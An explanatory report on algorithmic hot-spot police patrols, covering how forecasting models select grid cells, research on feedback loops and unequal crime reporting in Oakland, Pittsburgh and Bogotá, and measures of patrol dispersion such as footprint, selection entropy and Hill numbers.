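# Over-policing from algorithmic hot-spot patrols, and how patrol dispersion is used to measure it

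## What is hot-spot patrolling, and how does an algorithm choose the places?

Hot-spot patrolling means sending police officers on extra, regular patrols to very small places where crime clusters. A hot spot can be a street corner, a block, or one square of a grid laid over the city map, and is always much smaller than a police beat or district. Many forces now use a statistical model to choose the places. The model scores each small area by how much crime it is likely to have, and officers go to the areas with the highest scores. If the same few areas score highest week after week, people there may get more policing than they need, while people in areas with nearly as much crime get almost none. One way to check for this is to measure patrol dispersion, which is how widely patrols spread over a city's areas during a period.

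The argument for hot-spot patrolling is that crime is concentrated in a few places. About half of a city's crime happens at about 5 percent of its places, according to *Understanding and Responding to Crime and Disorder Hotspots* (Telep and Hibdon, 2019), a guide written for police. In Seattle, 1 percent of street segments (both sides of a street between two intersections) had 22 percent of all crime from 1989 to 2004, and those streets stayed among the worst in the city for all 16 years. A place counts as a hot spot if it has a lot of crime compared with the rest of its city, so a city will have hot spots even in a year when crime falls everywhere. Hot spots also occur outside the poorest neighborhoods. Telep and Hibdon describe a study of 56 drug markets in Jersey City that found some in better-off areas, while most places in the poorest areas were relatively free of serious drug problems.

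The idea of forecasting hot spots by algorithm dates from around 2009. Many of the early American programs have since ended or changed design, but predictive analytics are now part of everyday police systems, as the law professor Andrew Ferguson told the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). In Britain, Amnesty International UK counted at least 32 police forces that had used geographic crime prediction or profiling by early 2025. The Home Office's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations*, from April 2026, announced a national map that marks knife-crime hot spots down to 0.1 square kilometers, along with over £26 million for patrols and other measures in 27 forces. The map only locates clusters, but the government's research funder, UKRI, wants a broader one by 2030 that would also predict them.

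### What officers do at a hot spot

Hot-spot patrolling often involves less than the name suggests. The best-documented example for this report is Pittsburgh, where Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill ran a year-long field experiment with the city's police in 2017 and 2018 (*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, 2020). Officers patrolled their assigned hot spots between 911 calls, aiming for 15 minutes per shift, or 45 minutes a day over three shifts. They could drive through or get out and walk, leaving a marked car parked at the spot as an extra sign of police presence. Under department policy, they were to talk with residents, for instance to warn of possible violence or ask about dangerous locations, and to avoid zero-tolerance enforcement.

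Other programs work quite differently. In Los Angeles, commanders told officers to use spare time to "get in the box", a 150-meter square on the day's map, and let them choose their tactics. Some teams preferred to enforce laws against minor offenses, while others preferred to talk with people. In a Philadelphia experiment, new recruits covered their hot spots on foot 16 hours a day, five days a week. Trials have generally found that patrols reduce crime in the places patrolled, though by widely varying amounts.

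### The cycle of selection

The procedure repeats, and Pittsburgh ran it weekly. Analysts first divide the city into equal square grid cells. Pittsburgh's were 500 feet on a side, and 36 of them made up 0.5 percent of the city, which implies about 7,200 in total. A model then scores every cell from recent police data. The Pittsburgh models used crime reports and 911 calls to predict serious violent crime, meaning homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, excluding domestic incidents.

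The program then ranks the cells by score and sends patrols to those above a cutoff. The share of the city's area above the cutoff is the program's coverage, which is always small because officers have little spare time. Fitzpatrick and colleagues estimate that a department can usually patrol at most 1 to 3 percent of a city well, and their own program covered 0.5 percent. Cells just above and just below the cutoff may have almost identical scores, but only those above it get an extra patrol every shift. Pittsburgh softened this a little by choosing six hot spots in each of its six police zones, so that they could not all fall in one zone.

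Officers then patrol the chosen places. They may get the locations on a printed map at roll call or on a phone, as with the tool described in the College of Policing's *Crime hot spots mobile phone app* (2023). While they patrol, new crimes enter the records when victims or witnesses report them, or when officers discover them by being there. Drug possession is the standard example of discovered crime, and knife possession is another. The Home Office's *Protecting Lives, Building Hope* (2026), the British government's plan to halve knife crime, leaves knife possession out of its overall measure because police activity, particularly stop and search, influences the figures.

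Finally, the new records go into the data and the model scores every cell again. If some of those records exist only because a patrol was in the area, they can raise the area's score and bring more patrols, which then produce more records.

The Los Angeles version updated more often. Each day at 4 a.m., the software re-estimated its model on the previous 365 days of crime, ranked all the boxes in a police division, and put the top 20 on a map for officers. Those 20 boxes covered between 0.38 and 1.32 percent of the land, depending on the division.

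### Three ways to score a cell

A **moving average** ranks cells by the number of crimes recorded in each over a past window, such as 12 months. Each week, the window adds the newest week and drops the oldest. A robbery from eleven months ago counts as much as one from yesterday, so a single new crime has little effect on the order of the top cells.

**Kernel density estimation** produces the smoothed crime map familiar from police presentations. It places a small rounded hill on the map at the site of each crime and adds up the heights, so the hills form a peak where many crimes lie close together. The analyst has to choose the width of the hills, because narrow ones leave a separate spike at every address and wide ones blur neighboring blocks together. Unlike a simple count, this method can give a high score to a cell with no crime if the cells around it have plenty. The basic version ignores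 the dates of crimes within its time window, so the length of the window matters. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, used it as a stand-in for ordinary hot-spot policing, running it on Baltimore data with one month of crimes and again with a year.

**The self-exciting model.** PredPol, the best-known commercial system, used a method from earthquake science. An earthquake makes aftershocks more likely, and certain crimes behave similarly: a burglar who succeeds may come back, or someone else may notice the same weak lock. The model therefore gives each place a steady base rate and adds a temporary boost after every crime. In 2015 Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, published the formula they had tested in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. (Two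 of the seven authors co-founded PredPol, and five held stock in it.) For box $n$ at time $t$ it is

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega (t - t_n^i)}$$

Here $\lambda_n(t)$ is the forecast rate of crime in the box, for example in crimes per day. The background rate $\mu_n$ does not change from day to day, and it is large if the box had a lot of crime over the past year. $t_n^i$ is the time of the $i$-th earlier crime in the box, and the sum runs over all of these crimes. $\theta$ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, $\omega$ sets how fast this effect fades, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms.

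In an invented example, $\theta = 0.2$ and $\omega = 0.1$ per day. A new crime adds $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$ to the box's daily rate. This increase halves about every seven days and adds up to 0.2 crimes over all time. A quiet box with a background rate of 0.01, or about four crimes a year, jumps to 0.03 on the day of the crime. For a few days it ranks above a box that averages seven crimes a year but has had none lately, before falling back. A box with a background rate of 0.05 ranks above both throughout.

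Crime records don't show which crimes were aftershocks, so the software estimates the probability that an earlier crime triggered each one. It then uses those probabilities to recalculate $\mu$, $\theta$ and $\omega$, and repeats both steps until the values barely change. In this formula, a crime raises the forecast only in its own box. Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested a version in which a crime also raises the forecast in the surrounding area.

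### Chronic and temporary hot spots

A chronic hot spot has high crime for a year or more, sometimes for decades. Most are large commercial areas and the streets next to them, and police typically know them already. A temporary hot spot is a place where crime is likely to rise briefly above its usual level, perhaps because a gang dispute is escalating or one person is committing a string of robberies. Temporary hot spots occur throughout a city, including in small shopping areas and on residential streets.

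A 12-month moving average finds chronic hot spots well but will mostly miss temporary ones. A more sophisticated model does not fix this by itself, because any model that forecasts the number of crimes will favor chronic places, where most crimes happen. To find temporary hot spots, the Pittsburgh team instead trained a small neural network to forecast how far each cell would rise above its own one-year average. A normally peaceful street with one forecast robbery could then outrank a nightlife strip forecast to have its usual number.

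These methods are all place-based. Person-based prediction scores individuals instead; Chicago's Strategic Subjects List, for example, estimated each person's chance of being involved in a shooting, as shooter or victim.

### Four things that can be concentrated

People who say that an algorithm "concentrates policing" may mean the model's predictions, the patrols commanders assign, the patrols officers carry out, or the stops and arrests that follow. Each can be concentrated without the next one being concentrated, and figures for all four are available for Pittsburgh.

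*Predictions.* The models picked 72 cells a week, 36 in the areas due for extra patrols and 36 in comparison areas.

Police received only the first 36 cells on the list. The researchers had split each zone in two and switched the patrols between the halves every week, so no cell could be on the list two weeks in a row. Even a cell that the model ranked first all year was on it for at most half the weeks.

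Hot spots received an average of 35.5 minutes of patrol a day, less than the planned 45. Chronic hot spots got 13.8 patrols a week and temporary ones got 12.1. Comparison cells got 1.9 a week because officers, who hadn't been told about these cells, went to some of them on their own judgment. Chronic comparison cells got more patrols (2.6) than temporary ones (1.2), which fits the idea that officers know the chronic places without a computer.

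Police analysts reviewed more than 24,000 patrols and found four arrests made during a patrol or within 30 minutes after it. Two were for minor drug offenses, and two came from domestic disturbance calls.

Programs differ most in the last step. The English county of Hertfordshire's elected Police and Crime Commissioner, who oversees the force, reports that a patrol scheme there delivered 26,000 extra hours in its first year. Officers made 333 arrests, or one for every 78 hours, and carried out 680 stop and searches. Pittsburgh's patrols totaled 7,744 hours, with one arrest for about every 1,900 hours. The comparison is rough, because the two places probably count differently and Hertfordshire's patrols went to town centers. Still, the gap is large enough that you can learn very little from a map of patrol hours about how many people officers stopped or arrested.

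### Two definitions of over-policing

Fitzpatrick and colleagues define over-policing as "unnecessarily large amounts of police control and arrests", particularly in minority or poor communities. Semsar and colleagues call a neighborhood over-policed when its share of police exceeds its share of crime. For example, a neighborhood with 10 percent of the officers and 5 percent of the crime is over-policed, with a police-to-crime ratio of 2.

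The two definitions can easily disagree. Suppose a neighborhood has 20 percent of the crime and 20 percent of the officers, and the officers search every teenager they meet. The ratio is 1, so the neighborhood is not over-policed under the second definition. If it instead had twice its share of officers, but they chatted with shopkeepers and arrested nobody, it would be over-policed under the second definition but probably not under the first.

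The first definition is closer to what people complain about, but somebody has to decide what "unnecessarily" means. The second needs only arithmetic, but the result depends on which police hours are counted, as Pittsburgh shows. The hot spots on the police list had 71 of the city's 1,461 serious violent crimes that year, or about 5 percent, and they got all of the program's patrols. If only those patrols are counted, the hot spots got about 20 times their share. But the program's 7,744 hours were only about half a percent of the paid hours of the city's 755 uniformed officers below the rank of sergeant. If all those paid hours are counted, the same places got about a tenth of their share, leaving aside the time officers spent there on 911 calls. The crime total is also uncertain because it includes only recorded crime. Semsar and colleagues treat Baltimore's records as complete and list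 this among their study's limitations.

A definition that covers both is that an area is over-policed when it has more police presence, control or arrests than its need for protection justifies. It is under-policed when it gets less protection than that need justifies. A neighborhood can be over-policed and under-policed at once. After Freddie Gray, a 25-year-old Black man, died in 2015 of injuries he suffered in Baltimore police custody, the protests drew on anger in Black neighborhoods about heavy surveillance, wrongful arrests and how slowly the police came when residents called.

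## How can concentrated patrols over-police some areas and under-serve others?

A department can unintentionally send too many patrols to one area and too few to another. This happens partly because officer hours are fixed, so concentrating them on a short list of hot spots leaves out most of the city. It also happens because the crime records used to choose hot spots depend partly on where officers go and which residents call them.

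### The cutoff

Suppose a city has 1,000 grid cells and enough spare patrol time to cover ten hot spots for 45 minutes a day each. The model expects 5.2 crimes over the next year in the cell ranked tenth and 5.1 in the cell ranked eleventh. The tenth cell gets about 274 hours of patrol over the year, and the eleventh gets none. If the model uses a 12-month moving average, the eleventh cell can stay just below the cutoff for months.

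A small gap in recorded crime between two cells is usually due to chance. If crimes occur independently in both cells at the same underlying rate of five a year, the recorded totals will differ by two or more in nearly two years out of three. A cutoff can therefore give one street a year of extra patrols and a street just like it none because of random variation.

Departments have a reason to keep the list of hot spots short, since a longer list leaves less patrol time for each one. Patrolling ten hot spots for 45 minutes each takes 7.5 hours a day. The same time spread evenly over 1,000 cells would give each cell 27 seconds, and even a list of 20 cells would cut the time per cell to about 22 minutes.

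The cutoff also produces extreme police-to-crime ratios even when the data are unbiased. If the ten chosen cells have 10 percent of the city's crime and get all of the program's patrols, their ratio is 10. The other cells have 90 percent of the crime and a ratio of 0. Whether this is over-policing depends on what the patrols are for. Someone who wants to prevent as many crimes as possible with 7.5 hours of patrols would probably accept it, but someone who thinks protection should be proportional to need would not.

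### Hours from somewhere else

Officers at hot spots would otherwise spend that time elsewhere, mostly on general patrol between calls. How much the rest of the city loses depends on where those hours come from. The 7,744 hours of Pittsburgh's program equal about 65 minutes per year for each cell in the city. If every cell gave up an equal share, hardly anyone would notice, but people living in a selected cell would see a patrol car on most shifts.

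The loss is probably uneven. Pittsburgh's officers already favored chronic hot spots when they chose where to patrol. If a list of hot spots pulls officers away from places they would have chosen themselves, busy places just below the cutoff lose the most, because they get no patrols from the program and lose some of their ordinary ones.

### Oakland and the feedback loop

The concern that patrols might become more concentrated over time comes largely from *To predict and serve?* (2016). In that paper, Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who worked together at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, simulated predictive policing of drug crime in Oakland, California.

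To find out whether police records are biased, you need something to compare them with, and no city has a complete list of its crimes. Lum and Isaac studied drug crime because public health surveys ask people about drug use directly. They applied drug use rates from a 2011 national survey to a synthetic population of Oakland, a computer-generated one that matches the real city's demographics, to estimate the number of drug users in every 150-meter square of the city. By that estimate, drug use was widespread and varied mostly with population density.

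Drug arrests, by contrast, clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white, low-income areas that had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published formula on police drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. It mostly flagged places where police had already recorded drug crime. Under such a program, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was about the same for all groups. The simulated patrols did not add new crime records in this run, so all of the concentration came from the original records.

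To add feedback, they assumed that officers would find 20 percent more crime in every flagged square, and added the extra crimes to the data for the following days. Compared with the run without the extra crimes, the predicted crime rate in the flagged squares then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

The 20 percent is an assumption, and the simulation leaves out prevention. If patrols also prevented one crime in six, the two effects would cancel and the records would not grow. Patrols could prevent about that share of some crimes. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) compared places and times with and without algorithm-directed patrols in a large urban jurisdiction and found that the patrols reduced serious property crime.

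Records of drug possession probably depend on where police patrol. *Human in the Loop*, Isaac's (2018) doctoral dissertation, describes how New York's police shifted their enforcement of the law on public marijuana possession from transit and tourist areas to public housing projects in Brooklyn and Queens. Arrests rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003. Arrests by the housing police rose from zero to 3,769, while arrests by the transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57. Marijuana use can't have grown twentyfold in nine years, but a forecast trained on these arrests would have shown a huge increase in crime in public housing.

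Critics of the Oakland study pointed out that PredPol does not forecast drug crime, and that people don't always use drugs at home. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that research finds most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at parties and clubs. She also noted that the feedback result doesn't depend on the survey, because extra discoveries would distort even a perfectly representative set of records. Isaac cites emails to the San Francisco police in which PredPol's lobbyist listed drug crime among the crimes the company could predict. Still, the Oakland result applies most directly to crimes that police discover themselves, and many programs don't forecast those.

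### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains mathematically why the loop occurs. Its model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds one red ball for each recorded crime in A and one black ball for each in B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the corresponding area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn. The share of red balls is therefore both the estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol.

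The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime, which is a police-to-crime ratio of 1. Ensign and colleagues assume that officers discover crime at the true rate wherever they go, so any error in the outcome comes from the feedback loop.

Suppose a visit is equally likely to find a crime in either area, so each should get half of the patrols. A few extra red draws early on add red balls, which make red more likely to be drawn again. The split eventually settles at a random value, which follows a beta distribution (one of a family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1) set by the number of red and black balls at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every split is equally likely, including 95 to 5.

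With a lot of starting data, the split of patrols between areas stays close to where it began. Ensign and colleagues took starting counts from Oakland, where the two areas with the most drug records had 609 and 379. Even if these two areas had the same amount of crime, the first would keep getting about 62 percent of the patrols, and more patrolling would not correct the error.

If patrols find a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, a fair split would send about 48 percent of patrols to A and 52 percent to B. In the model, however, B's balls multiply slightly faster than A's, so in the long run all patrols go to B.

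The shift can be very slow, however. With 100 starting records in each area and one visit a day, A would typically still get about 43 percent of the patrols after a century. The shift is faster when the gap in crime is larger, patrols are more frequent, or the system drops old records, as PredPol does with its moving window of data.

**Adding reported crime.** Most crime records come from residents, who call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. To include them, let $w_d$ be the weight on discovered crime and $w_r$ the weight on reported crime, with $w_d + w_r = 1$. The discovery rates in the two areas are $d_A$ and $d_B$, and the reporting rates are $r_A$ and $r_B$. If $x$ is A's share of the balls, and therefore of the patrols, then on an average day A gains $x\,w_d d_A + w_r r_A$ balls and B gains $(1-x)\,w_d d_B + w_r r_B$. The split stops moving when A's share of the new balls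 equals its share of the balls already in the urn:

$$x = \frac{x\,w_d d_A + w_r r_A}{x\,w_d d_A + (1-x)\,w_d d_B + w_r (r_A + r_B)}$$

For example, suppose discovered and reported crimes have equal weight, and the rates for both are 0.1 in A and 0.3 in B. A then has 25 percent of the crime. If it also starts with 25 percent of the patrols, which is the right amount, the numerator is $0.05 \times 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.0625$ and the denominator is 0.325. Only 19 percent of the new records come from A, so its share of patrols starts to fall.

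Substituting the rates into the equation and simplifying gives $x^2 - 3x + 0.5 = 0$ for the stopping point. The solution between 0 and 1 is $x = 1.5 - \sqrt{1.75}$, or about 0.177. A has 25 percent of the crime but gets about 18 percent of the patrols, a police-to-crime ratio of 0.71. B has 75 percent of the crime and gets 82 percent of the patrols, a ratio of 1.10. Relative to each area's share of crime, A's shortfall is large and B's excess is fairly small.

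Ensign and colleagues solve the equation for any weights and rates. Slightly rearranged, their solution is

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\kappa - \sqrt{(1+\kappa)^2 - 4 s \kappa}\right), \qquad \kappa = \frac{w_r (r_A + r_B)}{w_d (d_B - d_A)}$$

where $s$ is A's true share of crime, here 0.25. The number $\kappa$ (kappa) is large when reported crime counts for a lot, or when the two areas have similar discovery rates. The larger it is, the closer $x$ comes to the fair share. With the same two areas and different weights, the formula gives these results:

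| Weight on reported crime | A's long-run share of patrols (fair share: 25%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 24% |
| 1 | 25% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that including reported crime reduces the feedback loop but cannot remove it. They are right, but the remaining effect can be small. In the example with rates of 10 and 11 percent, weighting reported and discovered crime equally leaves area A with 46.4 percent of the patrols instead of 47.6 percent, whereas using discovered crime alone would eventually have left it with none. Of the two busiest areas in Oakland, the busier one should get 56.7 percent of the patrols. It got nearly all of them in the urn model when only discovered crime was used, and would get about 60 percent under the formula with equal weights.

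### Correcting the records

The feedback loop arises because police find more crime where they go more often. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by deleting some of the discovered crimes before they reach the model. If police go to area A 90 percent of the time and area B 10 percent of the time, the program deletes each crime discovered in A with 90 percent probability and each one discovered in B with 10 percent probability.

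Suppose again that the rates are 10 and 11 percent, and that the officer makes 1,000 visits. The officer finds 90 crimes in 900 visits to A and 11 crimes in 100 visits to B. On average, the program keeps 9 of the crimes from A and 9.9 of those from B. The recorded crimes then match the true ratio of 10 to 11, even though A received nine times as many patrols. However, the program discards about 80 percent of the crimes the officer finds. It could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas, as survey statisticians do when they have interviewed too many people from one group.

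Reported crimes don't need this thinning because they don't depend on where the officer went. Since the correction changes only the input, a department could use it with software whose inner workings it can't see. Ensign and colleagues tested it with the PredPol formula in 300 simulated years. The forecast split varied widely from run to run without the correction, but with it the split still fluctuated around the correct value.

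Using this correction in a real department would take more than the simulation needed. The database would have to mark which crimes officers discovered and which ones residents reported. Every area would also need some chance of a patrol, but a strict cutoff gives most cells none, and cells that officers never visit have no discoveries to give extra weight to. The correction also assumes that discovered and reported crime both follow the true crime rate. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and warn that the correction may not work without it.

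### Unequal reporting

Victims in some areas report crime to the police much less often than victims in others. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested how much this affects predictive policing using survey data from Bogotá, Colombia. The city's chamber of commerce asks about 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they reported it. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who told the police ranged from 13 percent in one district to 33 percent in others.

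Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime that matched each district's population and victimization rate. They then deleted crimes at random so that the share left in each district matched its reporting rate. They trained one self-exciting model on all of the crimes and another on only the reported ones, and used each to select the top 50 one-kilometer cells, about 5.7 percent of the city, every day for 189 days. They repeated the whole process 50 times.

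The model trained on all crimes put about the right number of hot spots in each district, but the model trained on reported crimes put too few in some and too many in others. Usaquén had the city's highest victimization rate, at 18 percent, and its lowest reporting rate, at 13 percent. It got only 20.4 percent of the hot spots it should have. Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims reported the crime, got 126.1 percent, or about three extra cells a day.

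You can also see the gap in how much crime a cell needed before the model chose it. In Kennedy, the least dangerous cell on the list had an average of 0.27 true crimes a day. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15 percent of victims reported, it took 0.73, or 2.7 times as much. (These numbers are low because the simulation scaled down the city's population.)

The simulation did not include patrols, so it had no feedback loop. The over-policing and under-policing came entirely from differences in who reported crime, and a moving average produced much the same result as the self-exciting model.

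Akpinar and colleagues tried dividing each cell's forecast by its district's reporting rate. The number of hot spots per district came out about right, but the model often picked the wrong cells within a district because small counts are noisy. If 13 percent of victims report, a cell with ten crimes might have none on record one month and three the next. Dividing by 0.13 turns these into estimates of 0 and 23. To do better, a city would need separate surveys for hundreds of tiny areas.

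Bogotá's districts may differ more than those of other cities, and studies elsewhere disagree even on which groups report less. Isaac cites a British study in which most non-white groups, unemployed people and people on low incomes were less likely to report crimes, and an American one in which non-white victims were less likely to report them. The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, states that white and better-off people in the United States report less than Black people, Latinos and people in poverty. Akpinar and colleagues describe research in which assaults with a Black offender and a Black victim had the highest reporting rate, 44 percent, against 25 to 33 percent for other combinations. These studies cover different crimes, years and countries, which may explain part of the disagreement. Still, we can't assume that a program based on reported crime will over-police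 poor or minority neighborhoods, because it could under-serve them instead.

*Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews research on crime reporting and finds that people also report more when they see the police as just and legitimate, and that this matters more than whether they think the police are effective. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) introduces a method for finding possible reporting gaps using only crime records. It finds areas with similar crime patterns and flags any whose reporting profile differs from the others. A flag is a reason to look more closely, but it does not show how much crime is missing from the records.

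Evidence of violence also exists outside police files, since an injured person who never calls the police may still go to an emergency room. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) note in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* that combining police, hospital and ambulance data can identify stable hot spots of violence.

Dropping the algorithm would not necessarily help, because a commander who reads a map of reported crime is using data with the same gaps. *Selection Neglect in Policing Decisions*, a registered experiment, is designed to test whether people adjust for those gaps. It pays participants to patrol whichever of two neighborhoods has more crime, including unreported crime.

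### Does the model create the hot spots, or do the data?

Most of this research attributes biased feedback loops to the police records, but Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* that the choice of model can produce such a loop even when the data have no pattern. In their view, a self-exciting model assumes that one crime leads to more crimes nearby, and its predictions will reflect that assumption even in a city where it is false.

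One simulation used a grid of 1,600 cells where crime fell at random. At first, every crime had about a 30 percent chance of being recorded. Each day, the PredPol formula scored the cells, and crimes in high-scoring cells became more likely to be recorded, to represent the effect of patrols. After 48 days, the cells had separated into a heavily recorded group and a lightly recorded one, although the true crime rate was the same everywhere. A cell that had a few extra crimes by chance would get more patrols, which recorded more of its crimes and kept its score high.

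This shows that a loop can start without any real hot spots, but other tests by Chapman and colleagues suggest that the model alone is not responsible. When they removed the effect of patrols on recording, the formula correctly treated random crime as background, and no hot spots appeared. When they kept the effect but made it small, the cells did not separate either. They conclude that the reinforcement comes from sending out police based on the forecasts.

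Semsar and colleagues criticize the study on similar grounds. They point out that turning off the patrol effect changes the data but not the model, so the test can't show that the model is at fault. They also write that police went only to the ten top-ranked regions, in which case the cutoff could have created the hot spots even if the model had ranked all regions the same. Chapman and colleagues describe a rule in which recording rises gradually with the forecast, so the second criticism may not apply to all of their runs.

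The simulated crime levels also matter. One run had 16,000 crimes a day across the 1,600 cells, or ten per cell, while Pittsburgh has about one serious violent crime per cell every five years. When Chapman and colleagues used much lower numbers based on British police data, the model reinforced itself less, and they called the results inconclusive on bias.

The feedback loop occurs only when the model reacts to new records and patrols affect those records. Semsar and colleagues' simulation of Baltimore fits this, since both PredPol and ordinary hot-spot maps developed a bias once patrols affected the records. The bias from Bogotá's reporting gap comes from the data alone. Whether the loop or the reporting gap matters more in a given city depends on how much of its crime data comes from officers' own discoveries.

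### Forecasting only serious violence

Police departments and vendors often reply that their programs avoid the loop because they forecast only serious crimes that victims report. PredPol has said it uses no data on drug offenses, traffic citations or arrests. The makers of HunchLab, a competing product, said it relied on victims' reports of property and violent crime. Pittsburgh's police could make the same argument.

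The feedback loop has a mostly small effect on patrol allocation because the public reports most recorded crime. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report about 80 percent of the crimes that enter police records, and officers on the scene report about 6 percent. If crime that officers discover has a tenth of the total weight, the urn model gives area A 24 percent of the patrols, when its fair share is 25 percent. The error for serious violence is probably smaller still, since officers rarely come across a robbery in progress.

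Reported crime can still depend on policing. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities by the economist Steven Levitt, who found that a 10 percent increase in officers per resident was associated with a 1.54 percent increase in the rate at which people reported household thefts. If the same holds for neighborhoods, patrols would raise reported crime slightly, and the loop would continue in a weaker form. Police conduct can also reduce reporting. After officers in Milwaukee beat a man named Frank Jude, residents of minority neighborhoods made an estimated 22,200 fewer 911 calls than they otherwise would have. A model based on reported crime would have counted this as a fall in crime and sent fewer patrols to neighborhoods where some people had stopped calling for help.

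Officers can also record a crime as more or less serious than it was, or reject the complaint. Semsar and colleagues describe simulations by Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, that tested how much this would distort a self-exciting model. Adding crimes to the data noticeably changed the model once the increase reached 10 percent, but it took a larger reduction to make a difference. Small recording errors therefore seem unlikely to change the forecasts much, at least when they are spread across a city.

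The reporting gap shrinks for serious violence but does not go away. In 2018, American victims reported 63 percent of robberies and 61 percent of aggravated assaults, but only 38 percent of simple assaults. Akpinar and colleagues note that neighborhood disadvantage is linked to lower reporting of simple assault, but not of robbery or aggravated assault. Rape is the exception among serious crimes, with only 25 percent reported. Pittsburgh's models covered rape too, so their forecasts could make places where sexual violence is common look much safer than they are.

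Forecasting only serious violence also makes the cutoff for hot spots more arbitrary. Serious violence is so rare that most cells in a city the size of Pittsburgh have none in a given year, and a single shooting can move a cell above hundreds of others. Adding minor crimes to the data makes the rankings steadier but brings back more of the crimes that officers discover themselves.

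## How are patrol dispersion and repeated targeting measured?

Measuring patrol dispersion starts with a record of which cells a program selected in each period. Suppose a city has $N$ cells, and its program selects $k$ of them in each of $T$ periods, usually weeks. Let $n_i$ be the number of periods in which the program selects cell $i$, so the counts for all cells add up to $kT$. Published formulas use different symbols for these quantities, so White and Hunt (2022) proposed a standard set in *Measuring How Relatively “Good” a Hot-spot Map Is*.

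The measures are easier to compare in an invented city with 100 cells, where a program selects two cells every week for a year, making 104 selections. A *fixed* program picks the same two cells every week. A *rotating* program picks each of 52 cells in two different weeks. A *mixed* program picks one particular cell every week, plus one it has not picked before.

### Footprint

The footprint is the share of cells that the program selects at least once:

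$$F = \frac{\text{number of cells with } n_i > 0}{N}$$

The footprint is the share of the city that a patrol program ever reached. It is 2 percent for the fixed program, 52 percent for the rotating program and 53 percent for the mixed program.

A cell adds the same amount to the footprint whether the program picks it once or 52 times, which is how the mixed program has the largest footprint of the three while sending half of its patrols to one cell.

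The footprint also grows with the length of the record. It can't exceed $kT/N$, so a program with Pittsburgh's weekly coverage of 0.5 percent could reach at most 26 percent of a city in a year and 6.5 percent in three months. Footprints are comparable only between programs with the same coverage over the same length of time.

### Selection entropy

Fitzpatrick and colleagues devised selection entropy to compare how evenly different forecasting models spread their selections. They took the top 1 percent of cells in each model's weekly ranking, so their figures describe what the models chose and not where officers went. The first step is to work out each cell's share of all selections:

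$$p_i = \frac{n_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} n_j}$$

The entropy, in bits, is then

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $\log_2 p_i$ is the power to which you raise 2 to get $p_i$, so a share of one half gives −1 and a share of one eighth gives −3. Cells the program never selects add nothing to the sum.

Suppose the cell from each of the year's 104 selections is written on a slip of paper, and one slip is drawn at random. The entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions you need to find out which cell is on it, if you choose the questions well.

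For the fixed program, one question is enough, so $H = 1$. For the rotating program, the slip could show any of 52 equally likely cells, so $H = \log_2 52 = 5.70$. For the mixed program, the first question is whether the slip shows the permanent cell. Half the time it doesn't, and finding the right cell among the other 52 takes another 5.70 questions on average, so $H = 1 + 0.5 \times 5.70 = 3.85$.

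**The effective number of cells.** An entropy of 3.85 bits is hard to interpret, but $2^H$ converts it to the number of equally used cells that would have the same entropy. Ecologists use the same conversion for species, and *Distance-Based Functional Diversity Measures and Their Decomposition* defines the effective number of species as the number of equally abundant species that would be just as diverse.

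The effective number is 2 for the fixed program, 52 for the rotating program and 14.4 for the mixed one. So the mixed program reaches 53 cells but is only as dispersed as one that divides its patrols equally among about 14.

Differences in entropy are easy to underrate. An increase from 5 to 6 bits is only 20 percent, but it means that the effective number of cells has doubled. If two police districts select cells in the same pattern but have no cells in common, the effective number for the two together is twice the number for either, while the entropy is only one bit higher. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* calls this doubling the replication principle.

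Some papers use natural logarithms instead of base 2, as *Gut microbiota ecology* does for bacteria. The rotating program's entropy is then 3.95 instead of 5.70. The effective number is still 52, because you raise $e$ instead of 2 to the power of the entropy.

The footprint and the entropy are more closely related than they look. Both belong to a family of effective numbers called Hill numbers:

$$D_q = \left(\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

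The larger $q$ is, the more the result depends on the cells the program selected most often. With $q = 0$, the formula counts the cells the program selected at least once, which is the footprint before dividing by $N$. As $q$ approaches 1, the result approaches $2^H$. With $q = 2$, the result is one divided by the sum of the squared shares.

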